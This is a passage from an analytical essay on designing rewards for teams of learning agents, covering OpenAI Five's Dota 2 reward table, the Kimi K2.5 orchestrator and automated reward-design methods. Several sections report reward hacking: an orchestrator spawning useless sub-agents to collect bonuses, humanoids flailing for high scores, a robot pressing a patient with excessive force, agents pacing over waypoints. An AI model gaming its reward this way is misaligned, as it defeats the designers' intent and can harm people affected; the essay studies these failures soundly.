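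Reward design may also be easier in practice than these studies suggest. Identical robots can share one reward function, so a larger team need not mean more design work. Most participants were students or online workers with an hour or less, while a professional team can spend weeks on a reward, ask colleagues and start from one that already works. The self-driving papers suggest that extra time and expertise don't remove the errors, but they can't show how many the researchers had already caught.

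The single-agent studies are therefore a better guide to how much work each attempt takes than to how many attempts are needed. Each attempt probably takes more work for a team, since training is noisier and failures are harder to diagnose. The number of attempts probably depends on how many quantities the designer has to set separately. Practitioners in the Lunar Lander study had trouble setting eight, and a team with ten types of robot could need 55 if each kind of pair had its own penalty.

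## Large systems trained with hand-written team rewards

A team at OpenAI set 21 reward weights by hand for OpenAI Five, a group of five agents that play the video game Dota 2 together. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI Five and Kimi K2.5, a 2026 language model that learned to direct up to 100 helpers, are probably the strongest counterexamples to the claim that manual reward design does not scale.

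In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for an agent. At each step, a hero observes about 16,000 values and chooses among thousands of possible actions. The system, OpenAI Five, controlled its heroes with five copies of one neural network, which learned by self-play with PPO. It beat the champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

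### The reward table

Berner and colleagues measured success by wins but also rewarded events during the game. Every hero on the team received the full amount of a team reward, while only the hero concerned received a solo reward.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of its maximum | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
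| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking mega creeps (stronger computer-controlled troops) | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis (an item that revives its holder) | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier that carries the team's items | −2 | Team |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo |
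| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| Change in the hero's health, as a fraction of its maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Change in the hero's mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of its maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| The hero's own death | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing a friendly creep to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Solo |
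| Each second in the wrong lane (one of three paths between the bases) | −0.15 | Solo |

Killing an enemy hero and landing the killing blow on a creep both bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. The penalties for these events may look like mistakes, but they keep the total rewards from becoming too high. A killing blow on a creep is still worth about 0.4 overall. The designers had evidently thought about how the rewards add up, unlike most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study.

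Health counts for more in the reward when a hero has little left. Falling from full health to half reduces the reward by 0.56, and falling from half to zero reduces it by 1.44. Berner and colleagues chose this curve once and never tuned it.

The rewards loosely follow potential-based shaping, but its guarantee does not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing it, whereas potential-based shaping would deduct the reward when the gold was lost.

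### Adjusting for the opponent and the clock

Berner and colleagues subtract the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which makes the rewards zero-sum. If every hero on both teams collects 500 gold, each earns 500 × 0.006 = 3 and loses the enemies' average of 3, for a net reward of 0. If only one team collects the gold, its heroes get 3 each and the enemies get −3 each. Without this correction, both teams could have raised their rewards by avoiding each other and collecting gold for as long as possible.

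The other adjustment is for time. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so its later stages produce far more reward, and training would concentrate on those stages. Berner and colleagues therefore multiply every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Collecting 500 gold is worth 3 at the start and about 0.39 after 40 minutes, while a win is always worth 5. This decay restarts with every game, so it does not remove the intermediate rewards over the course of training.

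### Team spirit

Under the table alone, a hero would earn most of its gold and experience rewards for itself. Berner and colleagues control how much the heroes share with a single number, τ, which they call team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i has earned and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes on the team. Suppose hero A dies early in a game while helping hero B collect 300 gold. Counting only these two events, A has earned −1 and B has earned 1.8, so the average is 0.8/5 = 0.16. With τ = 0.3, A receives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.16, or about −0.65.

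| Hero | Earned | Received with τ = 0.3 | Received with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.65 | 0.16 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The team's total is 0.8 for any τ, but A benefits from the sacrifice only if τ is above about 0.86. Setting τ to 0 gives each solo reward only to the hero that earned it, and setting τ to 1 shares all rewards equally, like the two reward rules in the divided Overcooked kitchen. Unlike a difference reward, team spirit does not require estimating each hero's contribution.

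Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to eventually act for the team, which calls for τ = 1. They started lower because a hero learning to fight gets a clearer signal when its teammates' luck affects its reward less. In the main training run, they raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0. They later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and the software. They trained Rerun with τ = 0.3 for 13 days, then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to reach 1.0 but stopped when Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

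Smaller runs compared fixed values of τ early in training. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was best at the higher skill levels tested. The results support starting with a low value and raising it, but the test stopped long before the agents were strong. Berner and colleagues only conjecture that 1.0 would be best later. Rerun's success with 0.8 suggests that the exact final value was not critical, although Rerun also had the advantage of a finished game environment from the start.

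The right amount of sharing can also depend on the rules of the game. The skill of Rerun's heroes fell when they began to use an item called Divine Rapier, but kept improving in a repeat without the item. A hero that dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect that this made individual rewards too variable to learn from. The main run did not have this problem, perhaps because they added the item after τ had reached 1.

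### How much of the work was reward design

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using their knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only minor tweaks when the game changed. Their log of the ten-month main run lists 15 major changes, including new items, actions and observations, a larger network and three new versions of the game. None is a change to the reward, though the log leaves out small changes such as improvements to the reward weights.

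They also made many experimental changes to the training settings over the ten months, keeping some and reversing others. These settings included team spirit, the learning rate and the discount factor, but nobody has published how much time went into each. For Rerun, they reduced the schedule to four settings, of which only team spirit is part of the reward formula. Most of the recorded work was therefore engineering other than reward design, but the record is too incomplete to estimate the hours spent on the reward.

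The lane penalty is the best-documented case of trial and error. The agents had learned to move as a group of five in a single lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two. Berner and colleagues therefore assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. They later tested training without this feature and found that it had made little difference.

Some of the design work went beyond the reward. The designers wrote rules to buy the heroes' items and control the courier, so the agents did not have to learn either. Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis, was too strong for agents early in training, and they would have learned to avoid it permanently. The designers randomised its health in training so that even weak teams could sometimes kill it.

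OpenAI could not test many rewards at full scale, since Rerun alone took two months. By its own account, it set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. The reward produced a superhuman team but may have been far from the best one. An OpenAI team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. This suggests that the shaped reward missed something, since training on it had not favored this improvement.

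### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. In the comparison run, the discount factor gave a horizon of about three minutes, which reduced a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. For the sparse run, they had to change the discount factor to extend the horizon to an hour, which left such a win with nearly half its value.

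The sparse run surprised the researchers by learning to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for that program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The sparse run needed far more games than the shaped run to reach the same level, and it played the opening less well.

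The result is less surprising because self-play makes wins common however badly the agents play, as it did for the Generals.io agent. It means the team could learn to cooperate without the intermediate rewards. Those rewards made training much faster, which matters a lot when a full run takes months, but the experiment was too small to show whether wins alone would eventually have produced a champion.

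### A language model that directs other agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a language model that can split a task among several agents. The main model, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents, gives each one a subtask, and combines their results. If a user asks for the founding dates of 60 companies, for example, the orchestrator can have ten sub-agents look up six each at the same time. According to Kimi's announcement, the limit is 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

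Moonshot's researchers trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and the orchestrator treated their answers as observations, much like search results. The researchers chose this design because a final answer, whether right or wrong, doesn't show which sub-agents did well. With only one learner, the reward does not have to be divided, and the sub-agents do not change their behaviour while the orchestrator is learning. The researchers switched from smaller to larger sub-agents partway through training, but they controlled the timing.

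The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards sub-agents for completing their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so the policy eventually learns from the task result alone.

The r_parallel term is meant to prevent a failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. An untrained orchestrator probably divides tasks badly, so it earns more reward at first by working alone and never practises delegating. The two robots that learn to wait beside the table fail in a similar way.

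Rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents causes the opposite problem, called spurious parallelism. The orchestrator earns this reward by creating many sub-agents that do nothing useful. The r_finish term reduces the incentive to do this, because sub-agents with meaningless assignments may never complete them.

An invented example shows how the terms work together. Suppose an orchestrator solves 60% of its tasks when it works alone. When it divides the work sensibly, it solves 50% at first and 80% after practice. Useless sub-agents do not affect the success rate. The designer adds 0.2 to the reward for creating sub-agents and another 0.2 if they finish.

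| Orchestrator's behaviour | Early, with both bonuses | After practice, with no bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Creates useless sub-agents that never finish | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Creates useless sub-agents with trivial tasks that finish | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Divides the work sensibly | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With only the bonus for creating sub-agents, sensible division would earn 0.7 early on, less than the 0.8 for useless sub-agents that never finish. The second bonus reverses that order, but early on an orchestrator can still do best by handing out trivial tasks. After practice, sensible division is the best choice with or without the bonuses. It earns 0.8 without them and 1.2 with them, compared with 1.0 for trivial tasks with the bonuses. Removing the bonuses at that point stops useless sub-agents from earning more than working alone. If the designer removes them before the orchestrator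 has practiced enough, sensible division earns only 0.5, and working alone is again the better choice.

### Other ways to encourage parallel work

The reward was not the only thing that encouraged the Kimi orchestrator to delegate. Moonshot's researchers also limited the number of critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when sub-agents work at the same time:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

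The sum runs over the stages of a task. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps reduces the count to 19. Adding ten useless sub-agents that stop after five steps does not change it. The researchers also had to design training tasks that were hard to finish within the limits without parallel work, though none of these tasks told the model to work in parallel.

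Other developers have handled the same problems differently. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), orchestrators that began reinforcement learning without preparation made so many invalid calls that they fell back on answering directly. Training them first on examples of valid calls fixed this without an added reward for delegation. *COLLATOR* (2026) also starts with examples, but its reward penalizes each additional agent, whereas Kimi K2.5 received a bonus for creating them. Both choices can make sense, since Kimi K2.5 delegated too little and COLLATOR might have wasted computation. Whether to reward or penalize a behavior depends on what the agent already does. *E³-Orch* (2026) follows Kimi K2.5 in training only the orchestrator, and it rewards task performance, low cost and well-formed plans.

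### What the Kimi results can show

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Much of this advantage may come from memory, because the single agent scored 74.9% when it could clear its history as it ran out of space. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, sub-agents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and let the system reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

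These comparisons are between many agents and one, so they do not show how much the two added rewards helped. Measuring that would require a run with the same limits and training tasks but no bonuses. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works, notes that Moonshot has not published enough about the data, the optimiser or the effect of each component for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot has also not disclosed the schedule for removing the bonuses. An outside team could copy the three-term formula but would have to find the weights and the schedule by trial and error.

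### How far these systems refute the claim

OpenAI Five is strong evidence that designers need not write separate rewards for the many ways in which agents depend on one another. Its 17 available heroes had different abilities and allowed about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams of five, but the reward table had no entries for particular heroes or pairs of heroes. In a test of early training with 80 heroes, learning was only about 20% slower than with 17, apparently without any new reward terms. With minor changes, the same table was also used across several versions of the game, so the reward transferred well, at least within Dota 2.

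Kimi K2.5 is a weaker counterexample to premise 3 because only one of its agents learns. Freezing the other agents avoids the need to divide credit, but it also means they aren't trained to cooperate better. This was reasonable for sub-agents that could already search and write, but it would not work for five untrained heroes.

Both systems relied on reward components that their designers later reduced or removed. In Kimi K2.5 these were the two bonuses, and in OpenAI Five it was the selfish part of the reward, which disappeared as τ reached 1. OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards stayed. Neither system needed a new reward term for each added agent, and a single number, τ, controlled reward sharing in Dota 2.

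The designers of these systems also had a clear measure of final success that a computer could apply to huge numbers of attempts. A Dota 2 game has a winner, and many search questions have a known answer. A designer whose robots assemble furniture may not have an equally easy and reliable way to test whether the result is sturdy. Dota 2 players had also spent years working out which events lead to victory, and the OpenAI team could turn that knowledge into rewards, but a new industrial task may have no such experts.

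These cases show that hand-written rewards are tractable for some large teams. The systems required considerable resources, but in OpenAI Five's case these went mostly to computation and general engineering, and there is no sign that the reward work grew with the number of possible dependencies. Still, people had set the weights by hand in every method in Zhang's survey that combines several kinds of reward, and Zhang found no theory of when to reduce the weights.

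Both systems are also successes from well-funded companies. A team that gave up on a reward after months of work would be much less likely to publish a detailed account, so these examples cannot show how often the same approach fails.

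## Whether automated reward design removes the difficulty

Hand-written rewards for teams may fail because people are poor at writing them, or because coordination is hard to reward no matter who or what writes the reward. Automated reward design helps distinguish these explanations. A program can write and test dozens of rewards, so it should succeed where people fail if the human designer is the main obstacle, but should also struggle if the main obstacle is the coordination problem.

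### A language model in the designer's place

*Eureka* (2023) established the usual procedure for having a language model write rewards. People supply a description of the task, the environment's source code and a fitness function, which is a program that scores a trained agent on the task metric. A search then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several reward functions as code.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains an agent on each of them.
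3. The fitness function scores the agents, and the search keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The language model receives this reward, its score and statistics on how its terms changed during training, and writes new versions.

The experts surveyed by Booth and colleagues worked in much the same way, except that they did steps 1 and 4 themselves. Language models also need trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks for coding errors, but the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

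Su and colleagues report that in 2023, rewards written by GPT-4 outperformed those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is good evidence that the experts' rewards could be improved, but weaker evidence that the model understood the tasks better, because each search trained up to 80 agents (16 in each of five rounds), whereas participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four rewards each. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that such results come mainly from single agents, so they don't show whether a model can divide credit within a team.

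### What a common benchmark found

Later systems changed many details of this loop, and researchers tested them on different tasks with different language models, so it was hard to tell which changes mattered. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one framework. The paper compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, including opening a drawer, walking as a humanoid and scratching a patient's itch. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm on a given task. Five of the six methods trained 40 agents per search, eight in each of five rounds.

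REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines the better ones, had the strongest results overall. None of the other five methods consistently outperformed the rest.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a history of four turns of the search
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring each reward by task success
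- judging each reward by the version of the agent that earned the most from it, instead of the version at the end of training

Adding advice on reward engineering to the prompt had no clear benefit, and neither did adding the environment's source code.

In a separate test, Eureka could try 16 rewards on each of ten robot-arm tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were among the tasks the model had not already solved. In the main comparison, later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying many rewards and keeping the best, which a person could also do with enough time and computing power.

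BIRD offers little evidence about teams. All 21 tasks involve robot control, and the researchers don't describe a second learning agent in any of them. The four tasks with a patient use a trainer for independent PPO, a multi-agent algorithm, but that alone doesn't make them team tasks. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether automated rewards can divide credit (premise 3) or handle more dependencies (premise 4).

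### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of BIRD's researchers also watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent had done the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in the way they expected. In the humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as full success, but the raters judged the behavior of all nine unnatural. Agents that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed instead. To check whether the learning algorithm alone was responsible, the researchers wrote two simple routines by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained agents.

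One robot that had learned to scratch an itch scored well on the environment's reward even though it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

In both cases, the flaw was in a measure that people had written. Outside the ten robot-arm tasks, most of the methods chose the candidate whose trained agents earned the most under the environment's own hand-written reward, even though the language model never saw that reward's code. A better search would only have produced agents that exploited the flawed measure more effectively.

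One of the six methods, RDA, avoids such measures by having a language model watch videos of the agents and rate them. But some important quantities, such as force, are hard to see. When the human raters judged from video whether an agent had done its task, the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's score was 0.78 for the robot arms, but only 0.36 for the tasks with a patient and 0.26 for the humanoids. The language model's ratings were least accurate for the most successful agents, where they differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

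There were only two raters, and both had helped create BIRD, but most observers would probably agree that hopping backwards does not count as walking. The researchers expect the gap between scores and intended behaviour to widen as reward search improves, unless the objective or the feedback also covers how the agent does the task.

### Reward programs for teams

Urgun's GARDEN method provides more direct evidence because it writes rewards for teams. In the SMAX combat game, a language model developed one reward program using three practice battles, with teams of five or eight units. The model could read the source code, examine recorded battles and write its own analysis programs. Urgun then froze the reward program and used it to train new teams of ten for two battles the model had not seen. For comparison, two other searches used the same number of candidates but gave the model only standard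 reports or Eureka-style feedback.

| Source of the reward | Average win rate in the new battles |
|---|---|
| The game's default shaping | 51.0% |
| Search with Eureka-style feedback | 79.2% |
| Search with standard diagnostic reports | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 89.9% |

The learning algorithm and the battles were the same in every row, so the default reward must have limited the teams' performance. This supports the view that the human designer is a large part of the obstacle. However, the default shaping has a single term, which rewards reducing the enemies' health, and someone who worked on it for a week might have closed some of the gap.

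GARDEN's programs can give each agent a different reward, so the language model also had to divide credit among the agents. A reward developed for teams of five and eight worked unchanged for teams of ten, which is mild evidence that adding agents does not always require new design work. In addition to its gain in Forced Coordination, the method raised the return by 52.5% in a second unseen Overcooked kitchen.

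The search was still trial and error. The model wrote six programs for each game, and Urgun tested each program in three practice settings. The model could also request up to two trial runs per program. Including the runs on the default reward, there were up to 33 training runs per game, each about five million steps long.

GARDEN also automates some of the diagnosis by letting the model choose what to measure. In their Overcooked experiment, by contrast, Urgun and Gungor gave the model explicit measurements of which actions a reward favoured and who received credit.

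### Dividing a final reward automatically

Other methods learn intermediate rewards from the team's own experience, without asking a language model to write code. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, take the reward for a whole episode and spread it over time steps and agents:

rᵢ,ₜ = (step t's share) × (agent i's share of step t) × (reward for the episode)

The steps' shares of the credit add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares of each step. Suppose the two warehouse robots earn a reward of 1 for delivering the table. If the method assigns 40% of the credit to the step in which they lift it, and 70% of that to robot A, then A receives 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.28 for the lift and B receives 0.12.

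A neural network learns these shares from past episodes. It takes as input the agents' observations and actions, along with how the episode ended, and training adjusts it so that its predicted rewards add up to what the team earned. Kapoor and colleagues tested the method with MAPPO on three football exercises and three battles modelled on StarCraft. It did better than four other ways of spreading the reward. In football, it also matched or beat hand-designed dense rewards.

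These tests were easier than the tasks in premise 1 because Kapoor and colleagues made the reward "sparse" by adding up a hand-written dense reward and giving the total at the end. A team that lost a battle after doing a lot of damage could still receive more than a team that did none. If only victory were rewarded, a team that had never won would have a total of 0 to divide, so the method could help it learn only after its first win.

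Kapoor and colleagues also argue that their rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so preserve the optimal policies. But the potential in their proof depends on how the episode will end, and it doesn't return to zero at the final step. The shaping therefore doesn't cancel out, and each agent keeps its share on top of the team reward.

This could change which outcome an agent prefers. Suppose robot A can bring about a team reward of 10 and receive 30% of the credit, or a team reward of 9 and receive 60%. Adding its share to the team reward gives it 10 + 3 = 13 in the first case and 9 + 5.4 = 14.4 in the second, so it would choose the worse outcome for the team. Fixing each agent's total share would prevent this, but the method is supposed to adjust the shares to what each agent did.

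### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

ARMS, which Abboud and Gal published in May 2026, learns a new reward by ranking recorded behaviour. Training alternates between having the agents practise with the current learned reward and updating that reward. In each update, the algorithm compares pairs of short recordings and adjusts a reward network so that the recording that earned more of the original reward also earns more of the learned one. For example, if the network gives two recordings totals of 2 and 1, it assigns a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, to the first one being better. Training raises this probability if the first recording earned more of the original reward.

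Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward can preserve the Nash equilibria of the original task if it ranks all possible attempts in exactly the same order as the original reward. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's best attempt is then the same under both rewards, so its best policies are also the same. If this is true for every agent, whatever policies the others follow, the two rewards have the same equilibria.

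The proof assumes that nothing in the environment happens by chance. Otherwise, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 5 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1. The risky route is better on average, at 5.5. If the learned reward were 6 instead of 10, the three outcomes would stay in the same order, but the risky route would average only 3.5, so a robot maximizing the learned reward would take the safe route.

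Partners also introduce chance when they choose their actions at random, as agents trained with PPO do. The learned ranking is only approximate in practice too, because the network scores each agent's observations and actions separately and compares recordings of just 16 steps. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind ARMS but doesn't guarantee that the trained version preserves the equilibria.

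Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles on 30% of its squares. For 256 steps, each agent had to reach a target without colliding with the others, and it received a new target whenever it reached one. The environment gave an agent 0.01 for each waypoint it reached on a planned path to its target. To make this reward sparser, Abboud and Gal gave the accumulated amount only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. The table shows how much of the original reward the agents had collected by the end of training with IPPO, averaged over ten seeds. The hand-written potential was based on the distance to the target along rows and columns.

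| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Hand-written potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS collected 50% more reward than the hand-written potential with 8 agents and 92% more with 32. Its lead also grew as rewards became less frequent, from 40% with rewards every 10 steps to 99% with rewards every 30. When the environment gave rewards immediately, ARMS had no advantage.

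The hand-written potential was a weak baseline because it ignored obstacles and penalised agents for walking around a wall. A designer could have used the length of the planned path instead, since the environment already computed a path for each agent.

More seriously, the agents trained with ARMS in these runs hardly ever reached their targets. The teams of 8 and 16 reached about one target every two episodes, and the team of 32 reached two or three per episode. Many agents had learned to step back and forth over the same squares, which earned the waypoint reward about half the time.

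Abboud and Gal explain this as a feedback loop. Early in training, agents often block one another, so they record many similar attempts and the reward network learns little about anything else. The agents then learn from this limited reward and repeat the same behaviour. Raising the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the number of targets reached per episode to about 8 for the team of 16 and 30 for the team of 32, still less than one per agent. The published figures for targets reached cover only ARMS, so it is unclear whether agents without it did better or worse on the actual task.

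The agents trained with more exploration did learn to avoid one another. On 50 new maps, teams of 32 had about 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the hand-written potential and 7.8 without shaping.

Both the human designer and the coordination problem contributed to the failure. A person had written a waypoint reward that agents could collect by going back and forth, and ARMS learned to reproduce its rankings. The agents also got in each other's way, which limited the experience available for learning the new reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, November 2025) had likewise reported that giving each agent its own learned shaping reward worked no better than independent PPO without it, though the test covered only one environment, three agents and three seeds.

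### Asking a model which actions help

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, use a language model as a judge instead of a programmer. The model sees the situation before and after an action and decides, from one agent's point of view, whether the action helped the team. A small network then learns a score σᵢ for each situation, and agent i receives the change in its score:

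rᵢ = σᵢ(after) − σᵢ(before)

The size of the reward depends on how consistent the judgements are. If the model prefers the later situation in three out of four repeated queries, the difference in scores settles at ln 3, or about 1.1. If it prefers each half the time, the difference is 0. Contradictory answers therefore tend to produce no reward instead of a misleading one. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and gives no reward to an agent that stays still, so it doesn't strictly meet the conditions for preserving equilibria.

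Lin and colleagues compared rewards based on GPT-4o's rankings with hand-written ones in two grid worlds, with three seeds each. In the first, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. In the second, one agent cleared rubble while its partner healed victims, some of whom were behind the rubble. The hand-written individual rewards gave an agent 1 for each switch it pressed, piece of rubble it cleared or victim it healed, and 1 for reaching the goal in the first task. Agents with the GPT-4o-based rewards learned faster, reaching the best possible return within 250,000 steps in the first task and 210,000 in the second.

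The hand-written rewards were fairly crude. For example, an agent earned as much for clearing rubble that blocked nothing as for opening the way to a victim. In a third task, five pistons had to push a ball along. Lin and colleagues found no simple way to write individual rewards for this task by hand, so it had none for comparison.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the language model with a hand-written ranking rule. Agents trained with this rule also reached the best return in the switch task. Compared with agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings, they learned slightly more slowly in the rubble task and slightly faster in the piston task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ranking actions instead of assigning points to events, and people can rank actions too.

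Lin and colleagues also gave the language model a lot of help with coordination. In the rubble task, their prompt included the fact that the second agent would wait for its partner to clear a path, and listed which pieces of rubble blocked which passages. In the switch task, they instructed the model to assume that the other agent would take the best action for the team, because two agents that keep adapting to each other's choice of switch can get stuck. A person had therefore already worked out how the agents depended on each other, and had described it in the prompt instead of encoding it in numerical rewards.

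*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds potentials from pictures. The method draws the state of an 11-a-side football match and uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how well the picture fits a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". This similarity is the potential, so the team earns a shaping reward when the match comes to look more like the description. The potential is zero in the final state, as the guarantee requires.

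A football team's aims can change as it improves, so a second model processes a replay every 50 rounds of training and chooses which sentence to use next. After about 28 million steps, with a task reward only for goals, teams trained this way had a higher win rate than teams trained with three standard algorithms. They also had a higher win rate than teams trained with a potential calculated from 2018 World Cup data, which valued each position on the pitch by how likely it was to lead to a goal. Most of the other teams learned faster at first against the easier opponent, but they stopped improving against the harder one after about 15 million steps, with one player dribbling towards the goal while the rest drifted to the edge of the pitch.

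People wrote all the sentences the second model chose from, and the choice affected how the team played. The team took many shots when given a single sentence about attacking, and made many successful passes when given one about dribbling. A designer who uses this method no longer has to tune the points awarded for passes and shots, but still has to know what good football looks like.

### What people still supply

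These methods automate much of the tuning, but people still have to provide several things:

- A task metric. Eureka needs a fitness function, and TAR² and ARMS need a reward that separates better attempts from worse ones.
- The environment code. Someone has to build the simulator and decide what the agents can observe, and mistakes here can make a good reward fail.
- The diagnostics. In most methods, people choose the statistics that guide each revision. GARDEN leaves this choice to the language model, but people still decide which records it can inspect and how many trials it can run.
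- A check on behaviour. BIRD's researchers found camera views that hid the outcome of a task and task descriptions that were wrong, and people noticed the bad camera views after the model judging the videos had already scored them.

Even with a good task metric, someone has to decide how to combine results when a reward must work in several settings. GARDEN selects the program with the highest average improvement over its practice settings. Suppose one program improves the return by 30% in each of three kitchens, and another improves it by 150% in one kitchen but lowers it by 20% in the other two. GARDEN would select the second, because its average improvement is about 37%. A company that runs all three kitchens might well prefer the first, but a person would have to write that preference into the selection rule.

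### Whether automation ends manual design or moves it

Su and colleagues expect automation to end manual reward design. They argue that an instruction such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" works for two robots or twenty, and in hospitals or warehouses, whereas people have to retune numerical weights for each setting. GARDEN's results give this view some support, since the program for each game worked unchanged in battles or kitchens that the language model had not seen. Su and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, so training runs probably account for most of the cost of a search.

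The other reading is that automation moves the work from tuning rewards to specifying and checking the goal. Su and colleagues give the example of warehouse robots instructed to minimise collisions and maximise throughput. If one team makes 20 deliveries with three collisions and another makes 15 with none, that instruction doesn't determine which team did better. If a collision counts as much as w deliveries, the first team is better when 20 − 3w > 15, that is, when w is below about 1.7. A language model can choose a value for w, but the right value depends on how much a collision costs the warehouse. Su and colleagues accept that instructions such as "agents should cooperate" are ambiguous and that different models may turn them into quite different rewards.

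The second reading fits the current evidence better. Automated searches can find better reward weights and terms than people often do, and GARDEN shows that they can also help teams. But the humanoids that flailed and the agents that walked back and forth over their waypoints both learned from rewards with flaws that automation had not removed. Coordination also remains difficult when a program designs the reward, because TAR² has no reward to divide if the team never succeeds, and ARMS has little to learn from if agents block one another.

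The remaining work could still grow more slowly than manual tuning as teams get larger. A win rate is the same measure for five agents or fifty, so adding agents doesn't necessarily make the goal harder to specify. Checking behaviour probably takes longer, because someone has to notice when one agent among fifty has stopped contributing. None of these studies measured how many hours people spent specifying goals or checking behaviour.
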